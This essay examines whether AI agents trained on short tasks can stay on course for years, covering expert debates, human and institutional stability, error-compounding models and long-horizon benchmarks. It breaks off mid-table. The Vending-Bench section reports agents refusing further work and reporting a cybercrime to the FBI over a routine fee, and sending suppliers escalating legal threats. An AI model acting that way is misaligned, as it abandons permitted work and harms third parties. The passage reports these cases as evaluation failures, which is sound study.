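In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that somebody might build an AI with long-term strategies, but doubted that it would gain much from them. This was because the future becomes more uncertain the further ahead one looks, until even a very sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. Their main example is weather forecasting. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days.

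They expected an AI engineer to have a much larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one, especially if the human executive also had AI advisers. As evidence, they cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later ran firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and men who became doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argued that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

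They also didn't think an agent would necessarily catch up on the job. They estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, or about 54 million over 27 years, compared with perhaps a trillion in training. But this comparison counts only volume, and the 54 million tokens could all be about this one firm, unlike almost all of the training tokens.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected to the argument from chaos. She argued that information about the starting point is lost in systems whose states stay within fixed bounds, but wealth and technology have long been growing and are nowhere near their limits. Differences in growth therefore accumulate. A firm that grows by 5% a year will be 3.7 times as large after 27 years, while one that grows by 3% will be 2.2 times as large. She also thought the test scores showed only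 that intelligence tests stop being a useful measure of executives beyond a certain point.

Barak answered that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future, and that over long periods the rest is noise. Kosoy replied that the state a fast process settles into helps steer slower ones, so a planner can start with the slowest process and work back to the fastest. Both points apply to hearing aids. Everyone who will be over 70 in 27 years is alive now, so the agent can estimate demand decades ahead and decide when to build a factory. But the human competitors can make the same estimate with a population table and some arithmetic.

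In his reply to the essay, Christiano agreed that short training would make AI worse at complex skills that can only be judged after a long time, such as choosing the chip technology that will win over the next fifteen years. But he didn't think it would prevent simple behaviour with a distant aim, such as keeping a reserve and renewing patents. Training to predict the next word already gives models a good deal of knowledge about how the world changes over years, and he expected that developers could quickly fine-tune capable models to use it. He also noted a view that most long tasks provide plenty of early feedback to anyone who knows what to look for.

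This makes the chaos argument less discouraging for long-term coherence. If nobody can forecast year 20 well, chaining predictions won't help much, but the firm's human competitors have the same problem. An agent could keep the firm alive by saving money, watching for changes and replanning every quarter.

### What each argument assumes

Christiano's case assumes that lengths of time should be compared by their ratio. Suppose an agent's way of working has the same unknown chance of surviving each tenfold increase in length, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. If it has survived seven increases, reaching 100 days, the probability that it survives two more, reaching 10,000 days, is (7 + 1)/(9 + 1), or 80%. If time is instead counted in blocks of 100 days, the agent has survived one block and has 99 to go, and the same calculation gives (1 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about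 2%. Developers can test which way of counting fits better within the first 100 days, but they can't learn from that test whether it will still fit in year ten.

Ngo's doubt and the scale problem hold only if the years bring something important that the model has not learned to handle from short episodes or written history. Ruthenis assumes that training is unlikely to find a compact method for staying on track. He would be wrong if an agent trained only on tasks lasting hours kept working well for months without more training.

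Kokotajlo's recipe depends on whether the long examples bring out an ability that short training has already built or have to build it from scratch. A small number could be enough to bring it out, but building it might take far more. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on whether the predictable part of the distant future is simple enough for people to find too. If it is, an agent needs less foresight than one might expect to keep a firm alive for 27 years, and more of the difficulty lies in noticing when something has changed.

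## What do human lives and long-lived institutions show?

Andrew Wiles found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book when he was ten, and he finished proving it at 41. He had trained on homework, exams and a doctorate, none of which took more than a few years. Other people raise children, pay off mortgages and build up firms without having done it before. If training on shorter tasks is enough for people, it might be enough for AI agents too.

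The usual reply is that evolution supplied the training. Natural selection acts on whole lives, through the number of descendants each person leaves. People who lost interest in their children after three years left fewer descendants. On this view, a child starts life with the results of an enormous training run in which every episode lasted a lifetime. A language model has no such inheritance and must learn the same habits from text.

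Commenters on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* disagreed about how much evolution had trained humans to stay coherent over long periods. One doubted that our ancestors needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another answered that they had to plan many months ahead to decide where to live, where to hunt and how to raise children, and that many other animals plan that far ahead too. In a further reply, a commenter distinguished two kinds of coherence. Selection had a very long time to favour a lasting sense of self, emotional attachments and long-term memory, but people have had the tools of abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, or 2,000 generations of 25 years. The commenter concluded that our trouble with long projects is poor evidence that long tasks are much harder than short ones, because there had been so little selection for doing them.

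That reply also supports the original comparison. If selection had little time to favour seven-year proofs, people who complete them must be extending an older ability to a new kind of task. But that ability already covered long periods, since our ancestors spent fifteen years or more raising each child long before they could think about mathematics. People therefore show that coherence can extend from long practical projects to long abstract ones. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent trained on tasks of hours or days could extend it from short projects to long ones.

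### Is agency unusually hard to reproduce?

Ege Erdil uses evolution to argue for slow progress. In a 2025 podcast, he and Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch, discussed why they disagreed about when AI would transform the economy. Erdil thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, mainly because models were poor at agency, meaning carrying out plans and adapting them as circumstances change.

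Almost everyone can stay coherent over decades to some extent, so the ability doesn't look impressive. Erdil argues that this is a bad sign for AI, because when people differ little in an ability, selection has probably worked on it for a long time, and it will be hard for machines to match. In chess, by contrast, people differ widely. Getting chess programs from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Human bodies differ far less than that in, for example, how much food they need. He concludes that selection never did much to improve human chess ability, which made it easy for machines to surpass. He presents this as a tendency with exceptions.

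Erdil's evidence on AI included a Pokémon game in which Claude, Anthropic's model, took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave, although it could have told a human player the way out. He also described a puzzle with 16 numbered files, one of which holds a password. If any file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers, and every command costs a dollar. The password can only be in the last file, but reasoning models opened files at random. Because the puzzle takes only a minute, Erdil counts agency as a separate ability from staying coherent over a long context, and models were bad at both.

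Matthew Barnett accepted much of this but expected AI to acquire agency as it had acquired other supposedly hard abilities. AI had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such areas remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that computing power for AI had grown about a billionfold over those years and could not keep growing so fast. He also thought the list of remaining areas would get longer, since each advance had exposed abilities that people hadn't thought to include. Barnett thought the most important obstacle was AI's inability to keep a coherent picture of the world over a long time. He thought this might be solved within a few years, though he admitted that people had been saying so for a while.

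Erdil said that a clear, rapid trend on some measure of agency would change his mind. The growth of METR's time horizon partly meets that condition, at least for software. His argument from evolution also has a gap. People practise everyday agency constantly, while few study chess, so practice may explain some of the difference in how much people vary at the two. And if people vary widely in how well they stick to a thirty-year project, his rule implies that AI should find this kind of coherence easier to match than the everyday kind.

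### How steady are people?

Psychologists have followed people for decades, though they mostly measure personality and values rather than progress on a project. They usually rank everyone in a group on some trait, repeat the ranking years later and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the first ranking does not help predict the second.

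Atherton and three colleagues (2020) tracked the life goals of 508 students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992, 251 of whom took part again at about age 40. At both ages, people rated the importance of goals such as being wealthy, having children and helping others in need. The correlation between the two ages, corrected for measurement error, averaged .49 and ranged from .36 for economic goals to .63 for religious ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who cared more than most classmates about a goal at 18 had about a 66% chance of still doing so at 40, compared with 50% by chance.

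The correlation was .63 over the four years of college. If goals had kept drifting at that rate, with no tendency to return, it would have fallen to about .08 by age 40. The actual figure was .49, partly because change slowed after college. But the correlation between goals at 22 and at 40 was .55, so if people's goals at 40 depended only on their goals at 22, the figure would be .63 × .55, or about .35. The higher actual figure suggests that some people moved away from their earlier goals and then came back.

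This was one group from one university. Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements* describes a study of two larger Icelandic samples, of 485 and 1,339 young people, that also found life goals relatively stable over 12 years.

Personality has been studied much more. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies. The average correlation between trait scores measured 6.7 years apart rose from .54 in the college years to .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a newer meta-analysis of 178,503 people, found little further increase after age 25.

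Over longer intervals the correlations are lower. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 Americans with their teenage selves 50 years earlier and found an average correlation of .31, again corrected for measurement error. Depending on the trait, 20% to 60% of them had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found no significant stability in simple correlations for 174 Scots over 63 years. However, teachers rated the participants at 14, while the participants rated themselves at 77 and were also rated by people close to them, so the change of raters may have hidden some real stability.

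People can change a lot even when the correlation is high, because a whole group can change together without anyone changing rank. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) looked at average levels in data from 166,971 people. They found that the main personality traits change over a lifetime about as much as income and life satisfaction do, and often more.

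None of these figures measures how often people abandon a plan. A woman who wanted children at 18 and has three at 40 may rate the goal lower because she has achieved it. People are also free to replace goals they chose themselves, whereas a charity's agent has to keep the one it was given. Still, no charity would want an agent that held to its instructions as loosely as these students held to their goals. People who stick to something for decades usually have outside help, such as a lender who bills them every month or an employer who notices when they don't turn up.

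### How institutions outlast their members

Suppose the charity in our first example had entrusted its endowment to nine human trustees, each serving six years. By year twenty, nobody is left from the year-three meeting at which a donor gave money for nursing students only. The money can still reach those students, for several reasons. The charity's founding document and the donor's letter set out what the money is for, and a new trustee can read the originals instead of a predecessor's summary. Minutes and accounts show what earlier boards did. The trustees' terms overlap, so newcomers spend years working with people who know the job. If the whole board forgets the restriction, an auditor may find the mistake, and a court can order the trustees to correct it.

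Even so, most organisations don't last for decades. In official US figures, roughly half of new businesses close within five years and about two-thirds within ten. The famous survivors are a misleading sample. If half of all firms closed every ten years, whatever their managers did, about a thousand out of a million would still be open after a century, and many of their managers would probably credit the firm's traditions for its survival.

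Institutions also survive more easily than they keep their original purpose. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. The funds were to run for 200 years, and both did. But apprenticeships became rare, suitable borrowers were hard to find, and the managers used much of the money for other purposes. By the end, Boston's fund was roughly twice the size of Philadelphia's, although both had started with the same sum and instructions.

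Sometimes an institution has to change its purpose. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and turned to birth defects in 1958, when a vaccine was already bringing polio under control. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether we describe its original purpose as defeating polio or as protecting children's health. Any figure for how often institutions change their purpose would depend on many such choices. In many countries, a court can redirect a charitable gift to a similar cause when the original one has become impossible.

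An agent that starts each session from its files is more like a board of trustees than like Wiles, which is encouraging because no single session has to last for decades. But a new trustee with a different education and experience may ask why the fund pays out so much, while a new session of the same model is likely to find the payout rule as convincing as the last session did. People also had to work out the safeguards around trustees over centuries, often after thefts, so the success of institutions is better evidence that coherence can be built than that it would emerge.

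### Can every long project be split up?

Much of an institution's work can be divided by year. Trustees can award this year's scholarships without knowing much about how earlier trustees did it. Ngo relies on this kind of division in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* when he ends his time scale at one year. For larger undertakings he adds people instead of years, and he usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could outdo all eight billion humans working together for one year. He gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a longer project, and says that the parts of such projects rarely require the full context, though people often find it helpful.

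The finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does divide into subtasks. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any solution would produce an elliptic curve, a certain kind of cubic equation, that lacked a property called modularity. Ken Ribet proved this in 1986. Wiles then had to show that enough elliptic curves are modular to rule out Frey's. Another mathematician can check Ribet's part without following Wiles's. Fermat wrote the theorem down in about 1637, though, and for more than three centuries nobody knew what these subtasks were, so nobody could have assigned them.

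Some comments on Ngo's post point to the same difficulty. One commenter had raised a month of work on a new kind of lidar as an objection. That work would be hard to divide among strangers, since the useful product is one person's understanding of how everything fits together. The same commenter thought that working out which areas are promising enough to explore is an important human ability. Someone else noted that it takes years to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. An AI that had mastered every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for people.

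In Ngo's defence, nobody has to work out the whole split in advance. He says the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and go on from there. An endowment can run this way for twenty years, as long as someone occasionally checks whether the yearly decisions still add up to what the founders wanted. Franklin's managers could make a sensible investment every year while the loans to tradesmen dwindled.

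Wiles worked by trial and error too, but he needed to know more than the current subtask. In 1993, after seven years of work, he announced a proof that turned out to have a gap. The following year, after working on the gap with his former student Richard Taylor, he closed it by returning to a method he had given up about three years before. To repair the proof this way, a newcomer who received only the broken step would also have needed to know that the old method existed and exactly why it had failed.

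## What happens when models run for longer than they were trained to?

Wiles was able to repair his proof, but an agent that could never repair a mistake would have to avoid making any. If it gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the number of steps it can reach:

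n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without an error. At 99.99%, it has an even chance of completing 6,931. If the charity's agent answers letters and checks the markets every day, taking 100,000 steps over its twenty years, its error rate can be no higher than about 7 per million steps for an even chance of finishing without an error, or about one in 10 million for a 99% chance.

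The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models write one piece of text at a time, each based on what came before.) *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps an agent can complete, from 69 to 138. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to stall while agents become able to finish longer tasks.

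### When the agent can repair its mistakes

An endowment agent could easily correct many of its mistakes. If it files a donor's letter in the wrong folder, it can move the letter when it next looks there. Suppose that at each step an agent on course has a 1% chance of going off course, and an agent off course has a 20% chance of getting back. Let x be the long-run share of time it spends off course. Departures and returns must balance, so 0.01(1 − x) = 0.2x, which gives x = 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. The agent gets close to this figure within about 20 steps and stays there, whether the run lasts 100 steps or 100,000. If it couldn't correct its mistakes, the same error rate would give it less than one chance in 10⁴³⁶ of still being on course after 100,000 steps.

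Some errors are permanent, such as sending the scholarship money to a fraudster. If one error in 1,000 is permanent, the agent has an even chance of going about 73,000 steps without one. For an even chance over 100,000 steps, at most about one error in 1,400 can be permanent. This is the same limit as before, 7 errors per million steps, but it now applies only to errors the agent can't undo.

Whether an agent can undo an error depends partly on whether it notices the error. The overgenerous payout rule would take one line to change, but it will stay in place if nothing prompts the agent to question it. The model also gives old errors the same chance of repair as new ones, which is unrealistic because later plans depend on the old ones.

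### Does an agent get safer the longer it runs?

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a run which has gone well so far fails for good. If this rate is constant, the agent has a half-life, a fixed period over which its chance of still being on track halves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this simple model fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve did. The results covered 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, with each task's length measured by how long it takes a human.

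With a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent needs tasks about 1/70 as long as those it completes half the time, and for 99.9% they must be about 1/700 as long. For 80% success, the predicted ratio is 0.32. METR had measured lengths of 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close given how noisy the data were. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

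The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord noted that a group of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern even if none of them improved as they worked.

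He gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This was the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k controls how the hazard rate changes over time. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is smaller. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37. At 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the task length doubles.

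The difference matters a great deal over decades. Suppose an agent has an even chance of managing the endowment for one year without a fatal mistake. Its chances over other periods would be:

| | One week | One year | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 99% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| AI agents (k = 0.6) | 94% | 50% | 16% | 1.5% |
| Humans (k = 0.37) | 85% | 50% | 28% | 12% |

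A falling hazard rate gives the agent a small chance of lasting twenty years instead of practically none, but it also makes the first week riskier because more of the failures come early. Newer models have a lower hazard rate at every length, but k has changed little, so there is no sign yet that they are acquiring the human pattern.

The twenty-year column is very uncertain, since METR's tasks take people hours and the table extrapolates the curves to years. Even within METR's range, the data don't determine which curve is right. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the task length it gives for 99% success is 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

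A low k also doesn't prove that any agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose half of all endowments are easy, with a 1% chance of failure each year, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. In the first year, about a quarter of them fail. By the sixth year, nearly all the survivors are easy ones, and fewer than 3% fail that year. The group's hazard rate has fallen steeply, although each endowment's hazard rate stayed constant.

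### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by using a task whose steps are all about equally hard. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be a mistake in carrying out the steps.

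They tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although their greater knowledge was no help in the task.

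The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. This could have been because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To find out which, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a constructed history, varied the share of answers in it that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length had some effect. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

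The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Making models larger solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the history filled with errors.

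Explicit reasoning helped more. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

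If the second explanation is right, the protection may not extend to managing an endowment, because the agent can't work out year nine afresh and has to start from the decisions and balances of year eight. Telling a model to check its work did not reliably help. Some Gemma3 models did better at first but then filled their context windows with checking, and the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes as they checked.

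There are signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks too. The researchers reviewed failed runs that another team had annotated, and estimated that something similar had happened in 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. They admit that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in such cases.

They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With it, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. That was a good result for 2025, but an agent would need an error rate about 15 times lower to have an even chance of completing 100,000 steps without repairs.

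### Cutting a long run into single steps

A harness can do much better than this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system got every one right.

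The system gave each move to a separate agent. It collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a set number of votes, discarding any that seemed unreliable. Voting greatly reduces errors when the votes are independent. If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, and all the wrong votes agree, a wrong answer gets four votes ahead of the right one in about one in 100 million moves. That would give a 99% chance of getting through the whole puzzle.

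Sinha and colleagues gained very little from voting, probably because all the voters in a given turn read the same flawed history. In the Hanoi system, each agent handled only one small step. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar method as one of its baselines, which gives the model only the current position of the puzzle before each move. But the current position alone doesn't reveal whether an earlier move was a mistake.

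These results make the number of steps look less important. The Hanoi system took ten times as many steps as our charity's agent would need, but somebody had to divide the work into a million small pieces in advance. The position of the disks also contains everything needed to choose the next move, whereas an endowment's bank balance doesn't show that a donor restricted some of the money to nursing students.

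### Training on longer and longer tasks

For work that can't be divided in advance, the agent needs skill at long tasks, and developers can try to train this skill with a curriculum of gradually longer tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this with school mathematics. They linked simple word problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, the model works out what a babysitter earned, uses that to set the price of a wallet, and uses the money still needed for the wallet as the number of pages in a letter. They rewarded the model only for its final answer.

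Before Motwani and colleagues trained it, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 83% of single problems. Under the compounding formula, which assumes that errors are independent, it should have solved 69% of chains of two problems and 57% of chains of three. It solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require abilities that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

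The model was trained on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. On chains longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 0% to 3.5% for six problems, from 0.8% to 3.2% for seven, and from 0% to 2.2% for eight. So accuracy improved somewhat even on chains 1.6 times as long as the longest in training, but the longest chains that the model solved more than half the time had only two problems.

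Earlier stages of the training give slightly better evidence for extension. After training on chains of up to four problems, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, and training on chains of five added only 0.6 percentage points. But most of the improvement on chains of five probably came from getting the earlier problems right more often. Before any training, the success rate on chains of five was 53% of the rate on chains of four, and afterwards it was 52%.

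The gradual increase mattered. With the same amount of computation, models trained only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths got no better at chains of five or more. Motwani and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model. If training starts at the full length, so few attempts succeed that the number needed for a useful update grows exponentially with length. The number grows only in proportion to length if the model masters each length before moving to the next. But their proof assumes that practice on shorter chains teaches none of the extra skill that the next length requires. If that were also true of endowments, developers would have to train at every length up to twenty years.

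Other researchers have also found it hard to start training with long tasks. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), agents allowed many turns from the start fell into redundant reasoning and pointless actions, and training often collapsed. Raising the turn limit in stages worked better. More frequent rewards can also help. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO on simulated household tasks completed 76.7% of the short ones and 53.5% of the long ones. When training rewarded milestones along the way, it completed 96.8% and 92.9%. Some failures on long tasks are therefore due to the training method, though this experiment doesn't show what happens on tasks longer than those the model trained on.

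In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger agent, with 106 billion parameters, on much longer tasks. Its main task was to reproduce the results of machine learning papers by writing and running its own code, which can take more than 12 hours. They first had it imitate thousands of runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because these runs were too long for the context window, they cut them into overlapping pieces and put the instructions and the paper at the start of each piece. The agent's average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Its score on PaperBench, a test of this kind of work, rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100.

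The agent then went through reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and then six hours, and its score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. PaperBench gives partial credit, so these scores don't identify a longest length at which the agent passed. The gain after the two-hour stage may be a small example of training on shorter runs improving longer ones, because the agent's test runs had previously averaged almost nine hours. But the agent had already learned to imitate long runs by Claude, so it wasn't new to work of that length.

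The last three stages also brought small gains on other tests. The agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7. The improvement in bug fixing is evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds of work. It isn't evidence that the skill carries over to longer work, because fixing a bug takes roughly a tenth as long as reproducing a paper.

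### How far has skill stretched beyond training?

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test. Its agents used simple tools to sort, filter and edit tables. At every step, the agent saw all the tables made so far and two suggested actions, and had to choose the right action and write the command for it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on jobs of four actions, completed all 20 new jobs of that length, 5 out of 20 with eight actions, and none out of 20 with sixteen.

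The researchers also tested single decisions with every earlier step corrected, so that errors couldn't build up. Beyond the fourth step of the sixteen-action jobs, the model still chose correctly only 50.4% of the time. A better explanation than compounding errors is that the later steps looked unfamiliar, because more tables had accumulated on the screen.

When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, the same model completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-action jobs, which were four times as long as those it had trained on. This was substantial help, though, because the researchers' software needed the right action in order to choose what to show. Telling the model which table mattered while leaving everything visible helped less. For the endowment agent, this suggests that a harness could make year fifteen look much like year one if it could identify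 which of fifteen years' records are relevant on a given day.

The model's small size may also have been part of the problem. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which had no training on this kind of work, completed 16 of the 20 sixteen-action jobs when every table was visible.

Two other experiments allowed agents more turns or tool calls than they had in training. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trained agents to gather information in at most 20 turns and then allowed them 50. These agents kept their large lead over agents trained by other methods, and one succeeded 26 percentage points more often than the agent it was compared with. *ASTER* (2026) trained a model with a limit of 50 tool calls per problem, and the model reached 83.0% accuracy when the limit rose to 256.

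An agent can use far fewer turns than its limit allows. *IterResearch* (2025) raised a research agent's limit from two turns to 2,048, and the agent's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%. But at the highest limit, it took only about 80 turns on average.

| Test | Longest in training | Longest tested | Factor | Result at the longest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | 5 linked problems | 8 | 1.6 | 2.2% correct, up from 0% |
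| *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* | 20 turns | 50 allowed | up to 2.5 | 26 points ahead of a rival method |
| Nie and colleagues, all tables visible | 4 actions | 16 | 4 | 0 of 20 jobs |
| Nie and colleagues, only relevant tables visible | 4 actions | 16 | 4 | 18 of 20 jobs |
| *ASTER* | 50 tool calls | 256 allowed | up to 5.1 | 83.0% correct |

The clearest success in the table is therefore a run of four times the trained length, or two doublings, achieved only with help. Getting from a ten-hour episode to the twenty-year endowment takes 14 doublings in calendar time, or almost ten in hours of skilled work.

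The gap looks much smaller when measured in steps. KLong's agent averaged 733 turns after imitating Claude. Managing an endowment with quarterly reviews takes about 4,000 actions, or 5.5 times as many. The busier version takes 100,000 steps, which is about 136 times KLong's average, or seven doublings.

Most of these experiments used small models, and the leading companies' models may extend their skills much further. Outsiders can't calculate the factor for those models without knowing how long their training episodes last. There is also no established theory for predicting it. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

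Like simulated decades, these experiments leave out most of the changes that real years bring. The words in Sinha and colleagues' dictionary kept the same values throughout, and the rules for moving disks did not change over a million moves.

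## How long have agents stayed on course in practice?

Adding numbers and moving disks are narrow tasks. Running a small business is more like managing an endowment, because the agent has to deal with suppliers, money and the results of its own earlier decisions. Researchers have been testing agents on simulated businesses since early 2025.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether an agent would keep doing a job made up of easy tasks. The agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. It looked for wholesalers with a search engine, ordered stock by email, set prices, and sent instructions to a second agent, which filled the machine and collected the cash. Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

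Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the wholesalers' replies and estimated how sales of each product would respond to its price. The simulator then adjusted sales for the weather, the season and the day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time. The agent could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and keep notes in three kinds of database.

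The scores are now only of historical interest, since the models date from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but it sold nothing in its worst run. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well once and failed within a few days in its other four runs. The agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest through the calendar, reaching day 222.

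### How the vending businesses collapsed

Most collapses began on the expected delivery date given in the supplier's email. That morning, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error message. The agents often treated this error as a crisis, whereas a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

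In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided the business had failed and announced it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI and refused to do any more work. An agent built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, just before its goods arrived, and then sent the supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent started describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of using the required format and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

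A few agents recovered. One built on Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up by message 245. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on a delivery email that its goods had arrived after all, and went back to selling. So an agent may still recover after being off course for most of a run.

The timing of the agents' failures doesn't fit the explanation that their context windows filled up. Sonnet's agents stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after their window had filled. Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped on day 25, 86 days before theirs was full. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day sales stopped and the day the window filled. With so few models, that estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75), so I give more weight to the individual gaps.

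GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. *YC-Bench*, the simulated start-up, later varied the visible history from 20 to 50 turns for four models. Three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four did worse with histories longer than their best length. What the history contains may matter more than how long it is. An agent that has sent twenty desperate emails can see them when it writes the next one, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic test could see their own wrong sums.

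### A whole simulated year

The second version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, made the simulated business harder to run. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait and switch, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

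Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages as of 24 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Balance at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
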